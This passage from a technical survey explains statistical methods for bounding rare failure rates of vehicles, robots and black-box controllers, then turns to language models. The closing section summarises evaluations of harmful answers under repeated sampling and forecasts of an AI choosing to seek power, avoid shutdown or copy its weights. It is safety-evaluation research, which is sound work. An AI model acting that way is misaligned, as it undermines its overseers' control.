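$$p \;\le\; \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the weighted results. A better proposal can shrink the middle term, but not the last one. At 95% confidence with $\alpha = 0.5$, the last term is about $17/N$, compared with $3/N$ for failure-free plain testing. With 10,000 runs in the example above, the bound would usually be about $1.7 \times 10^{-3}$. This is correct, since the true value is $10^{-5}$, but it is weaker than the $3 \times 10^{-4}$ that 10,000 plain runs without a failure would give.

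Even a perfect proposal $s$, covering every failure in exactly the right proportions, would need about 1.7 million runs to bring the bound down to twice a true value of $10^{-5}$. Plain counting would reach the same bound more often than not with about 600,000 runs.

The method works better for more common failures, where the variance term matters most. Dietrich and colleagues wanted to certify *viable initial sets*, sets of starting states from which a system should meet its specification. In their first experiment, a car had to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. They calculated the set of safe starting states for a car that brakes at 8 m/s², then simulated one that brakes at only 3 m/s². About 0.85% of the starting states in the set led to a crash, mostly near its edge. The gap between the importance-sampling bound and this figure shrank roughly in proportion to $1/N$, while the gap for the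 plain bound shrank only in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$.

The other experiment used a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a true failure rate of about 1.37%. After a million runs, importance sampling gave an upper bound of 1.38%, a real improvement in precision over the 1.43% from plain sampling. The learned failure region left out some real failures, but 85% of the method's runs were ordinary ones, which could still catch them. Failures were not rare here, since a million plain runs would contain over 13,000 of them. The experiments don't show that the method can certify a bound on the probability of a rare failure.

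### Assuming a shape for the failure region

An assumption about the shape of the failure region can save far more runs than a defensive mixture. Suppose the testers assume that if the car stays in its lane in one gust, it would also stay in its lane in any weaker gust from the same side. They simulate one gust of 4.2 standard deviations from each side, and the car stays in its lane both times. Under the assumption, only stronger gusts can cause a failure, so the failure probability is at most $2.7 \times 10^{-5}$, the probability of a stronger gust. Plain simulation would need about 110,000 runs without a failure to establish the same bound at 95% confidence.

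Arief and colleagues extend this idea to many disturbances at once. They assume that the failure region is *orthogonally monotone*, meaning that making any disturbance more extreme never turns a failure into a success. For example, the two disturbances might be how slippery the road is and how late a pedestrian steps out. If the car stops safely in one run, it must also stop safely whenever the road is no more slippery and the pedestrian steps out no later. On a graph of the two disturbances, each safe run therefore rules out failures in a rectangle.

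Everything outside these rectangles might be a failure, so its total probability is an upper bound on $p$. With many safe runs, the region's boundary becomes jagged and the region becomes hard to sample from. Arief and colleagues therefore train a neural network to give a smoother boundary, then adjust it until everything the network labels safe lies inside the rectangles. An optimisation program finds all the points outside the new boundary where disturbances are most likely, and the proposal has a normal distribution centred at each one.

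This avoids the problem with regions A and B because the testers now sample from a region they defined themselves. They can check, without running the simulator, that the proposal covers all of it. If the network's boundary is poor, the upper bound becomes looser but stays valid, apart from ordinary sampling error.

The assumption is reasonable for slippery roads, but less so for cameras. A vision network might miss a pedestrian at dusk and detect the same person at midnight, when the headlights stand out more. If the testers assumed that more darkness always makes detection harder, they would wrongly rule out the failure at dusk after a safe run at midnight. A failure inside one of the rectangles would refute the assumption, but finding none doesn't confirm it.

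Arief and colleagues also simulated an automated car following a human-driven car whose acceleration changed at random every four seconds. Each run lasted 60 seconds, and plain simulation produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. The new method gave upper and lower bounds on the crash probability, and the results suggested that subset simulation and the simplest cross-entropy method underestimated it. But the system is only close to orthogonally monotone, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), an extended version of the work, still needs the same assumption and leaves weakening it to future research.

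### Tests on vehicles and robots

In 2020, Sinha and colleagues compared their own method, *neural bridge sampling*, with others on six problems. It resembles subset simulation but replaces the strict thresholds with a gradually increasing weight on dangerous runs. It uses the slope of the safety score to move runs towards failure and trains a neural network to reshape the distribution at each stage, which makes consecutive stages easier to compare.

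Sinha and colleagues gave each method the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the problem, and repeated each experiment ten times. The errors below are the square roots of their mean-square errors.

| Problem | Failure probability per run | Plain simulation | Subset simulation | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial two-variable problem | $3.6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 109% | 13% | 7% |
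| Car climbing out of a valley | $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, first design | $2.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, second design | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing game, AttentionAgentRacer | $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing game, WorldModelRacer | $9.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Other researchers had formally verified the valley car's neural controller for a range of starting positions, with the car starting at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave it a small random starting speed, which the proof didn't cover, and it failed about once in 60,000 runs. The failures formed a thin, irregular region, where subset simulation did worse than plain simulation.

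The racing results show that average performance is a poor guide to rare failures. The two controllers, which steer from images, had nearly identical average scores, 903 and 899. But AttentionAgentRacer was about two and a half times as likely as the other to have a disastrous run, defined as a score of 150 or less.

Sinha and colleagues could measure these errors only because they had reference values. For the valley car and the rockets, these came from 50 million plain simulations. Each run of the racing controllers took up to a minute, so they ran only 2 million, and even the reference values were uncertain. At a failure probability of $10^{-9}$, 50 million plain runs would probably contain no failures, so they could not be used to check the accelerated estimate.

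*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied importance sampling to traffic. The surrounding vehicles drove normally most of the time but occasionally made a dangerous move, such as cutting in. A network learned when they should do this, and a weight corrected each crash for how unlikely the move would be in normal traffic. Most moments on a road involve no danger and teach the network nothing, so Feng and colleagues removed them from the training data, which cut over 99.7% of the time steps in most of their highway settings.

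On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ of 400-metre runs in normal traffic and, before weighting, in 0.32% of runs in the adversarial traffic. With the adversarial traffic, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 runs instead of 190 million, or about 2,100 times fewer. That count excludes the simulations used to train the traffic. Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million simulations in normal traffic, and the resulting estimate agreed with the one from the adversarial traffic.

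Such a method can easily go wrong. Feng and colleagues had earlier trained the network on data it collected with its own current behaviour. The traffic caused more and more crashes, which looked like progress, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low. Collecting the data with a fixed behaviour solved the problem. They could tell the estimate was too low because they had the results from normal traffic.

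They then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with simulated vehicles. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. By their calculation, normal traffic would have required more than 20 million runs, which is too many to drive on a track to check the result. If the car also had a fault unrelated to the dangerous moves, not seeing it in 156 runs would show only that it affects less than about 2% of runs.

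More recent work uses importance sampling both to test robots and to train them. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict which situations are likely to make a robot fail. They used its predictions to choose dangerous bumps and hollows for a simulated four-legged robot. The original controller's estimated failure rate was $3.6 \times 10^{-4}$ per run, based on about 120,000 weighted runs. After six rounds of training, with the network also controlling when the robot switched to the newly trained controller, the estimate fell to $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$.

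The same number of plain runs would have produced about 43 failures before training and 18 after, which is already enough to suggest an improvement. The dangerous terrain produced at least 681 failures with the original controller, but precision doesn't improve in proportion to the extra failures, because the weights vary. The proposal includes 1% uniform sampling at each step, which limits the weight of a single step to 100. The weights multiply over a run, though, so two steps at the limit would give a weight of 10,000.

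Unequal weights matter even more in small experiments. He and colleagues also ran 50 trials with a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. They estimated that the failure rate fell from 11.2% to 3.7% in the improved system, with a 95% interval of 1.3% to 6.6% for the lower rate. The weights were so uneven that the 50 trials had an effective sample size of only about 12.

These intervals treat the risk network as fixed and don't account for its errors. The same network selects the training situations, the controller, and the tests. If it underestimates the risk of some kind of terrain, the robot gets little practice there, may use the wrong controller, and rarely faces that terrain in the evaluation. A separately trained network for selecting the tests would be less likely to make the same error, and plain runs wouldn't rely on any risk network.

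## Certificates built from sampled behaviour

Even a perfect estimate of how often a car crashes in simulation covers only runs as long as the simulated ones. The lane-keeping proof covered an endless drive. The car's next offset is $f(x_t) + w_t$, where $f$ is the combined effect of car and controller, and the gust $w_t$ is at most 0.1 metres. The car never leaves its lane if $|f(x)| \le 0.9$ for every offset $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the proof needed no other fact about the car. Earlier we knew that $f(x) = 0.8x$. Suppose now that nobody knows $f$, but engineers can place the car at any offset on a windless day and measure where it is one step later.

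Sampling can't cover every offset, so a certificate can either rely on an assumption about how $f$ behaves between measurements or apply only to most offsets.

### Filling the gaps with smoothness

Divide the lane into $N$ equal cells, measure $f$ at the midpoint of each, and suppose that every measurement gives $|f| \le 0.8$. The usual assumption is that $f$ has a known *Lipschitz constant* $L$, a limit on how fast it can change:

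$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,|x-y|.$$

Every offset is within $1/N$ metres of a midpoint, so $|f(x)|$ is at most $0.8 + L/N$ everywhere in the lane. This is at most 0.9 if $N \ge 10L$. With $L = 2$, twenty measurements are enough to prove that the car stays in its lane forever, for any gusts within their limit. The result is a worst-case claim, with no failure probability or confidence level.

The number of measurements needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If each of $d$ variables runs from $-1$ to $1$, the cells become cubes and the engineers need about $(10L)^d$ measurements. With $L = 2$, that is 160,000 for four variables and about $10^{13}$ for ten, which would take 325,000 years at one measurement per second. Random sampling doesn't avoid this. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) derives a sample requirement for certifying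 a barrier function, and this requirement also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

Engineers need fewer measurements if they place them well. Where $|f|$ is small, one measurement covers a wide stretch of lane, so they need closely spaced measurements only near the edges. If $f$ is $0.8x$, this cuts the number from $10L$ to about $2.7L$ when $L$ is large. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (2021) studies the general problem of how few measurements can certify the maximum of an unknown function. It assumes that some valid $L$ is known, but notes that the smallest valid $L$ rarely is.

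The number of measurements needed depends on $L$. If the engineers know that $L$ is at most 0.9, one measurement is enough, because $f(0) = 0$ then implies $|f(x)| \le 0.9|x|$. Without a known limit on $L$, no finite number is enough, since $f$ could rise to 2 and fall back between two neighbouring midpoints. A thousand good measurements rule out every dangerous $f$ with $L$ up to 100, but a steeper dangerous $f$ could still fit them.

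For the mechanical parts of a car, engineers may be able to get a reasonable $L$ from physics. For a neural controller, engineers who have the weights can multiply together the largest amplification of each layer. The product is a valid limit, but often a very loose one. Five layers that each amplify a change at most tenfold give a limit of 100,000, even if the whole network never amplifies anything more than threefold. A reasonable $L$ is even harder to find for a braking network, because the network has to switch from "don't brake" to "brake" somewhere, and near that switch a tiny change in the scene causes a large change in the car's motion.

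### Estimating the constant from data

Measuring $f$ at many pairs of points and taking the largest slope between any pair gives a lower bound on $L$, but the proof needs an upper bound. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* suggests this method for closed loops whose controller solves an optimisation problem at each step, and calls the result a lower bound.

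*Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) suggests using *extreme value theory* to extrapolate from the largest slopes in the data to the largest slope possible. Hydrologists use the same theory to predict the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of records. This is better than taking the largest slope seen, but it assumes that the steepest parts of $f$ follow the same pattern as the rest.

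Suppose the lane-keeping software has a bug. It divides by the offset, so when the car is within a tenth of a millimetre of the centre, the result overflows and the car swerves a metre and a half. Everywhere else, $f(x) = 0.8x$. The faulty strip takes up one ten-thousandth of the lane. All slopes measured outside it are exactly 0.8, so any extrapolation from them also gives 0.8. For a 95% chance that at least one pair of neighbouring points touches the strip, the engineers need about 30,000 pairs. That is the same $3/p$ they would need to find the swerve itself, so estimating $L$ from data doesn't reduce the amount of sampling they need.

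### Fitting a barrier certificate to samples

*Scenario optimisation* does not need $L$, but it allows a few exceptions. The engineers choose a form for the barrier certificate, such as a polynomial, with $m$ adjustable coefficients. They record $n$ steps of the real system, each consisting of a state and the state that followed. The certificate's value must not rise from one state to the next, so each recorded step gives one inequality on the coefficients. A computer then looks for coefficients that satisfy all $n$ inequalities, without using an equation for $f$.

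The fitted certificate may still break its condition on steps that nobody recorded. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, use a standard result about how often. With confidence $1-\beta$, the condition fails on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of steps drawn in the same way, provided that

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\alpha}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + m\right).$$

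For $\alpha = 1\%$, $\beta = 10^{-6}$ and ten coefficients, this comes to about 4,760 samples. As in ordinary testing, the number grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$.

The number of coefficients matters because the computer chose them to fit these very samples. If the conditions are convex in the coefficients, though, no more than about $m$ of the samples determine the solution. Deleting any of the others would leave it unchanged, so they work almost like fresh tests. A certificate in the form of a neural network isn't convex in its weights. For such cases Wu and colleagues replace $m$ with the *VC dimension*, a measure of how many different patterns a family of functions can fit, and the requirement becomes

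$$n \;\ge\; \frac{5}{\alpha}\left(\ln\frac{4}{\beta} + v\,\ln\frac{40}{\alpha}\right).$$

With a VC dimension $v$ of only 10, that is about 49,000 samples. More simply, the engineers can fit the certificate to one set of data by any method, then check it on fresh data. About 1,380 fresh samples without a violation support the same claim, however complicated the certificate is.

Either way, a barrier proof has no room for exceptions. If $B$ may rise on 1% of steps, the system may cross into the unsafe region on one of them. *Data-driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) closes this gap by bringing back the Lipschitz constant. If the violations occupy a small enough region, every point in it lies close to a point where the condition holds, so $L$ limits how badly the condition can fail. Tightening all the conditions by a margin $\varepsilon$ then makes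 the certificate valid everywhere, with the stated confidence. But the permitted fraction becomes

$$\alpha = \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L}\right)^{d}.$$

The number of samples again grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With $\varepsilon/L = 0.1$ and ten coefficients, a system with four state variables needs about 476,000 samples, and one with ten state variables needs about $5 \times 10^{11}$.

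For quadratic certificates, *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* gives a formula for $L$ that depends on the size of the certificate's coefficients, but the engineers need $L$ to compute those coefficients. When disturbances are random, the condition concerns the average value of $B$ after a step, which the engineers have to estimate from samples. Wu and colleagues object that the paper's error bound for this estimate holds for a function chosen in advance, whereas $B$ was chosen using the data.

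### Guarantees for a single step

Wu and colleagues consider guarantees over many steps generally infeasible for a black box without a constant like $L$. They certify one step at a time instead. All three of their guarantees hold with confidence $1-\beta$ and cover at least a fraction $1-\alpha_1$ of the states in the safe set, measured by volume:

1. From each covered state, the next state is safe with probability at least $1-\alpha_2$. The evidence is one recorded step from each of many random states.
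2. The claim is the same, but the evidence is many steps from each state. This requires a simulator or some other way of restarting the system from the same place.
3. The guaranteed probability varies from state to state. It is $1 - h(x) - \lambda$, where $h$ is a fitted barrier function and $\lambda$ is the most it may grow on average in one step.

Repeating steps from the same state helps expose bad states. If at least 5% of disturbances would push the system from a given state out of the safe set, 45 tries from that state will reveal this about 90% of the time.

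With $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 5\%$ and $\beta = 10^{-6}$, the first method took 15,053 samples for a system with two variables and 114,253 for one with seven. The number of samples depends on how many coefficients the polynomial has, which in these experiments was $2^d$ for a system of dimension $d$. It therefore grew with dimension here, although Wu and colleagues write that it doesn't depend on dimension.

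The first two methods don't need a polynomial. Wu and colleagues use a function $h$ that equals $-1$ outside the safe set and is never negative inside it, and require that $h$ after each step is at least a hundredth of $h$ before it. If every sampled step ends inside the safe set, a function that is zero everywhere inside it meets this requirement. If even one step ends outside, no choice of coefficients can meet it. So the methods issue a certificate exactly when no sampled step leaves the safe set, which a tester could check by counting exits. Counting needs about 5,500 samples to support the first guarantee, whether the system has two variables or seven.

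The third method can also give a useful answer when some steps fail. In a model of two interacting species, it guaranteed at least a 30% chance of staying in the safe set from a state near the edge, where simulation gave 44%. Near the centre it guaranteed 97%, and simulation gave practically 100%. A conventional method that knew the equations and the distribution of disturbances could guarantee nothing from the state near the edge.

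Wu and colleagues also tried all three methods on CARLA, a driving simulator. When the car only had to keep its speed between 20 and 60 km/h, every method certified it, the third with a probability of about 98% per step. In a harder task, the car had to stay 5 to 15 metres behind another car, with a speed difference of at most 20 km/h, while the other car's speed varied at random between 45 and 75 km/h. The first two methods couldn't certify this even with $\alpha_1$ at 25% and $\alpha_2$ at 50%. The third gave a guarantee that averaged about 84% over the safe set. That is weak for a single step, since a system with an 84% chance of staying safe at each step has only a 17% chance of staying safe for ten.

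### From one step to a whole drive

Wu and colleagues say that their guarantee can be applied again at every step while the system runs. They argue that as long as the system is in the safe set, its current state has a high probability, measured by volume, of being one of the covered states. They acknowledge that this doesn't ensure that every trajectory is safe.

But a moving system doesn't visit its states in proportion to their volume. In the example of the car with the division bug, the faulty strip takes up a ten-thousandth of the lane, so 4,760 random single steps have a 62% chance of all missing it. A certificate that covers 99% of the lane would still be true. Yet the controller steers the car towards the centre, where the strip is. On a windless day, a car that starts anywhere in the lane reaches the strip within 42 steps and swerves out of the lane on the next.

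Gusts help a little, because they keep pushing the car away from the centre. If the gusts are spread evenly between 10 centimetres left and 10 centimetres right, the car hits the strip about once in 1,250 steps, which is still eight times as often as you would expect from the strip's volume.

The theorems hold for any distribution of sampled states, so engineers could sample the states that the car actually visits, most easily by recording whole drives. Five drives of 1,000 steps each would reveal the bug about 98% of the time, while 5,000 scattered single steps would reveal it only about 39% of the time. The usual $3/p$ rule then applies, with each drive counting as one test.

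In *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) sample runs of several steps to map where a system is safe, which can be more useful than a single failure rate. They cover a region with small cells and call the system "almost safe" there if the next step leads out of the covered region from at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the cells' centres. They require $\ln\beta/\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ failure-free runs, the same number as in simple counting.

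Weng and colleagues describe the result as a region where the system stays safe "indefinitely with high probability". This goes further than their definition, which is again based on a count of cells and covers only one step ahead. If one cell in 10,000 is bad and that cell is in the middle of the lane, the car is almost safe by this definition but still leaves the road. Longer runs make such a cell much easier to find. But hour-long runs can't show what happens in the second hour, when a sensor might overheat, unless the engineers assume that the second hour is like the first.

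### Conformal prediction

A different approach starts with a model that predicts the system's behaviour and measures how wrong the model tends to be. Suppose a network predicts the car's next offset. The engineers record $n$ further steps, calculate the size of the prediction error for each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. *Conformal prediction* takes the error in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

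and calls it $\hat q$. The next offset will then be within $\hat q$ of its prediction with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For example, with 99 recorded errors and $\alpha = 10\%$, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest.

The argument assumes only that the old errors and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the sorted list, so it is among the $k$ smallest with probability at least $k/(n+1)$. This requires no Lipschitz constant, and it holds even for a bad network, though $\hat q$ will then be large.

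Small values of $\alpha$ require many recorded errors here as well. The position $k$ can't be larger than $n$, so the engineers need at least $1/\alpha - 1$ recorded errors. For an error probability of one in a million, that is 999,999. With fewer, the interval is infinitely wide.

The probability $1-\alpha$ is also an average over all the samples the engineers might have recorded. With 99 recorded errors and $\alpha = 1\%$, $\hat q$ is the largest of them, and new errors exceed it 1% of the time on average. For the sample they actually have, the engineers can be 95% confident only that new errors exceed $\hat q$ at most 3% of the time, which is the $3/n$ bound for failure-free testing.

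Complete drives from independently chosen starting points are exchangeable, but successive steps of one drive aren't, because glare that causes the network to make an error now will probably cause another a moment later. To cover all $K$ steps of a drive, engineers can allow each step an error probability of $\alpha/K$, so that these add up to $\alpha$, which requires about $K/\alpha$ recorded drives. Alternatively, they can score each drive by its largest weighted error over all steps and apply the rule to those scores. Exchangeability also fails if the road or the policy changes after the recordings, a problem covered in "When operation differs from the tests".

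Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) combine conformal prediction with reachable sets in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*. They train a network to imitate the unknown dynamics and use it to predict the path from each starting state. Conformal prediction puts a margin around every point on the path, and a verifier checks that the widened path stays clear of unsafe states. They also train the policy to keep its widened paths safe.

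The tests covered seven simulated settings, including lane following, drones and a navigation task with 72 observed variables, far too many for a grid. In a setting where a cart had to balance a pole, the new method gave useful guarantees for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the five existing training methods gave one beyond 20 steps. On some drone tasks, two of those methods gave similarly long guarantees, but only because their drones had learned to stay roughly where they were. Over periods longer than the method could certify, its policies rarely broke the safety rules, and never much more often than those of the best alternative.

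The certified probabilities are modest, however. Suppose the verifier approves the widened paths from a share $v$ of $N$ random starting states. Ma and colleagues then bound the probability of a safe run by

$$\left(v - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta).$$

They used $\alpha = 10\%$, $\delta = 5\%$ and 2,000 starting states. Even if the verifier approves every state, the formula gives only 83%, so the best possible certificate, even for a perfect policy, is that at most 17% of runs fail. The conformal prediction step also used 1,000 recorded runs of the real system. If all of them were safe, counting them would show with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of runs fail.

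The theorem behind the formula also requires the margins to hold with probability $1-\alpha$ from every fixed starting state, but conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states. The margins could hold for nine-tenths of the starting states and always fail for the rest, perhaps those closest to the edge of the lane. Subtracting $\alpha$ from the first factor, instead of multiplying by $1-\alpha$, accounts for this possibility and lowers the result by less than one percentage point.

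The widened paths still have advantages over a count. If a new obstacle appears on the road and the policy doesn't react to it, engineers can check the old paths against the obstacle without recording new runs. A designer can also see where a path comes close to danger, and the training procedure can use that information to improve the policy. For these purposes, a margin that holds nine times out of ten may be good enough.

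### Learning a barrier with kernels

Casablanca, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *LUCID*, present a tool that goes from recorded steps to a barrier certificate for a system with random disturbances. The difficult part is the average value of $B$ after one step from a state $x$. LUCID estimates it by combining the values of $B$ at the recorded next states:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[B(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t = x\right] \;\approx\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(x)\,B(x_i^{+}).$$

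Here $x_i^{+}$ is the state that followed the $i$th recorded state. The weights $v_i(x)$ come from a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two states are, so steps that began near $x$ generally count for more. LUCID builds $B$ from a few sine and cosine waves and finds their amplitudes with a linear program. The program checks the barrier conditions on a grid, with an extra margin to cover the points between.

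The fitted $B$ then gives the finite-time bound from "Proving safety from a known model", with data in place of the equations. Casablanca and colleagues used 1,000 recorded steps for each of four systems:

| System | Steps covered | Certified probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system, one variable | 15 | 93.07% |
| Nonlinear system Barr₂, two variables | 5 | 63.17% |
| Nonlinear system Barr₃, two variables | 5 | 51.63% |
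| Car with a neural controller, overtaking | 5 | 53.66% |

Simulations from selected starting states gave about 95% to 100%. The linear system shows how loose the bounds can be. It closely resembles the lane-keeping car, with $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + w_t$, and it starts within 0.5 of the centre and is unsafe beyond 0.9. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 or less, the true probability of failure within 15 steps is below one in ten billion. LUCID's certificate gives an upper bound of almost 7% on that probability.

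One reason to accept a looser bound is that it covers every starting state in the set, including the worst. Counting failures from random starts gives only an average. Computing the bound is slow when there are more variables. The overtaking car, which has three, took 94 minutes.

The certificates for Barr₂ and Barr₃ don't yet apply to the real system. Casablanca and colleagues state that the certificates establish safety only for the behaviour estimated from the data. To cover the real system, LUCID can widen its conditions to allow for every system within some distance of the estimate. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same construction and states the requirement explicitly, a radius $\epsilon$ such that the true behaviour lies within $\epsilon$ of the estimate with probability $1-\zeta$.

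The data alone can't determine a radius that is valid for a finite sample, because that radius depends on how irregular the true system might be. It therefore plays much the same role as the Lipschitz constant. LUCID also assumes that the recorded steps are independent and that the engineers can observe the full state, which a camera doesn't provide.

Casablanca and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel. Every function associated with it is analytic, which means that its values on any short stretch determine it everywhere else, so they are wrong to write that these functions include all smooth functions. No such function exactly describes a car that behaves perfectly except in one narrow strip, although some come close. So the assumption excludes the kind of fault that the division bug causes. A thousand random steps would miss that strip 90% of the time, and LUCID would then produce the same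 certificate for the faulty car as for a sound one.

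## Estimating rare failures of language models

A language model is also a policy. Its observation is the text so far, and its action is the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

The methods for cars can't easily be applied to language models. Subset simulation, for example, keeps the runs in which the car came closest to a pedestrian, but nobody has an equally good measure of how close a model that refused a request came to giving instructions for a weapon. Engineers also know roughly how often roads are wet, but the frequency of dangerous prompts is harder to estimate because users choose what they type, and some keep rewording a request until it works.

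At one billion queries a day, a failure probability of $10^{-8}$ per query means ten expected failures a day. Showing by counting failures that the probability is at most $10^{-8}$ takes about 300 million queries without a failure. A company with this much traffic receives that many in about seven hours, but it would have to check every answer, and any failures it found would already have reached users.

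Both the query a user sends and the model's answer to it are random. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the model's answer to query $x$ is a failure, then the failure probability per query is the average of $p(x)$ over the queries that users send.

### Asking the same question ten thousand times

A model that refuses a request once may not refuse it every time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without using jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

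Another model judged the answers, since nobody could read millions of them. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of the requests would appear to have a harmful answer from the judge's errors alone. This judge was probably more accurate than that, given the low figure for Olmo-3-7B. But measuring a failure probability of $10^{-8}$ requires a judge with far fewer false alarms, or people to review what it flags.

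Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can shift $p(x)$ by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one query is therefore a poor guide to $p(x)$ for the queries users will actually send.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the small values of $p(x)$ as an early warning. A test of 1,000 queries may produce no failures, but some of those queries came closer to one than others. The method works as follows:

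1. Take $m$ evaluation queries and measure $p(x)$ for each.
2. Turn each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. The $k$th highest has about a fraction $k/m$ of the queries at or above it.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the fraction on the other.
5. Extend the line to a fraction of $1/n$. This gives the score to expect from the most dangerous of $n$ queries, which converts back into a probability.

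Suppose the line shows that one query in 100 has $p \ge 10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has $p \ge 10^{-4}$. On the $\psi$ scale, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the size of the exponent of $p$ by the same proportion, here a third (from 6 to 4). The most dangerous of 10,000 queries should then succeed about 0.2% of the time, the most dangerous of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the most dangerous of a million about 6.5%.

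The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values tends to follow one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the fraction of values above a high score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues assume this type by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, which is suggestive but not a proof.

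They tested the method mainly on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents, with 100,000 model-written queries for each. In most tests, "failure" meant that the tested model produced one specific sentence, because its token probabilities give the chance of that sentence without sampling. The comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the scores, instead of a line to the top ten. The last two columns give the typical factor by which the forecasts were wrong, calculated from the average logarithmic errors.

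| Quantity forecast | Evaluation queries | Deployment queries | Top-ten line | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest $p(x)$ among the deployment queries | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries with $p(x)$ above a threshold | 100–1,000 | — | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1,000 | 10,000–500,000 | 19 | 330 |

For the highest $p(x)$, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the typical factor of 47 reflects some very large misses. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. This advantage is important because an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is.

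A dangerous answer can have many wordings, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test. They sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. The forecast of the highest $p(x)$ was typically wrong by a factor of only about 1.5. But 100 answers are too few to measure a probability much below 1%, so this test provides little evidence about very rare answers.

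The method also worked on behaviour that no user was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions, such as to act as a sales assistant). Using prompts from this set, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy its own weights elsewhere. When no evaluated prompt made the bad option more likely than not, the method's forecast of that option's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for a forecast based on the normal distribution.

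These forecasts all assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, that the ten highest scores already belong to the tail that matters, and that the tail stays straight beyond them. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of at most about three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion queries in a day requires six. They don't give error bars, and they list uncertainty estimates as future work.

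The method would fail if there were a separate cluster of bad queries. Suppose one query in 50,000 is in an unusual dialect, and the model answers half of these harmfully. An evaluation of 1,000 queries misses the cluster 98% of the time. The ten highest scores then come from ordinary queries, and the line fits as well as before. The forecast from the line above is about 1,300 failures per billion queries, but the cluster alone adds 10,000. The evaluation would need about 150,000 queries for a 95% chance of including even one from the cluster, by the $3/p$ rule.

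The experiments were unlikely to contain such clusters, because in the main tests one model following one instruction generated all the queries about a given substance. Real traffic mixes languages, tasks and motives.

### Sampling from an altered model

Forecasting extrapolates across queries, but importance sampling can estimate $p(x)$ for a single query when harmful answers are very rare. The proposal distribution is a copy of the model, altered to fail more often and used only for measurement. Each failure $y$ that the copy produces gets the weight $p(y)/q(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the original model's probability of giving that answer and $q(y)$ is the copy's.

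In one respect this is easier than for traffic. Nobody knows the exact probability of a strong gust, but a language model computes an exact probability for every token, so anyone with access to these probabilities can calculate the weights exactly. However, the weight of an answer is the product of its tokens' weights. If the copy makes each of ten tokens twice as likely, the weight of the whole answer is $1/1024$. Small differences per token can therefore make the weights of long answers very unequal.

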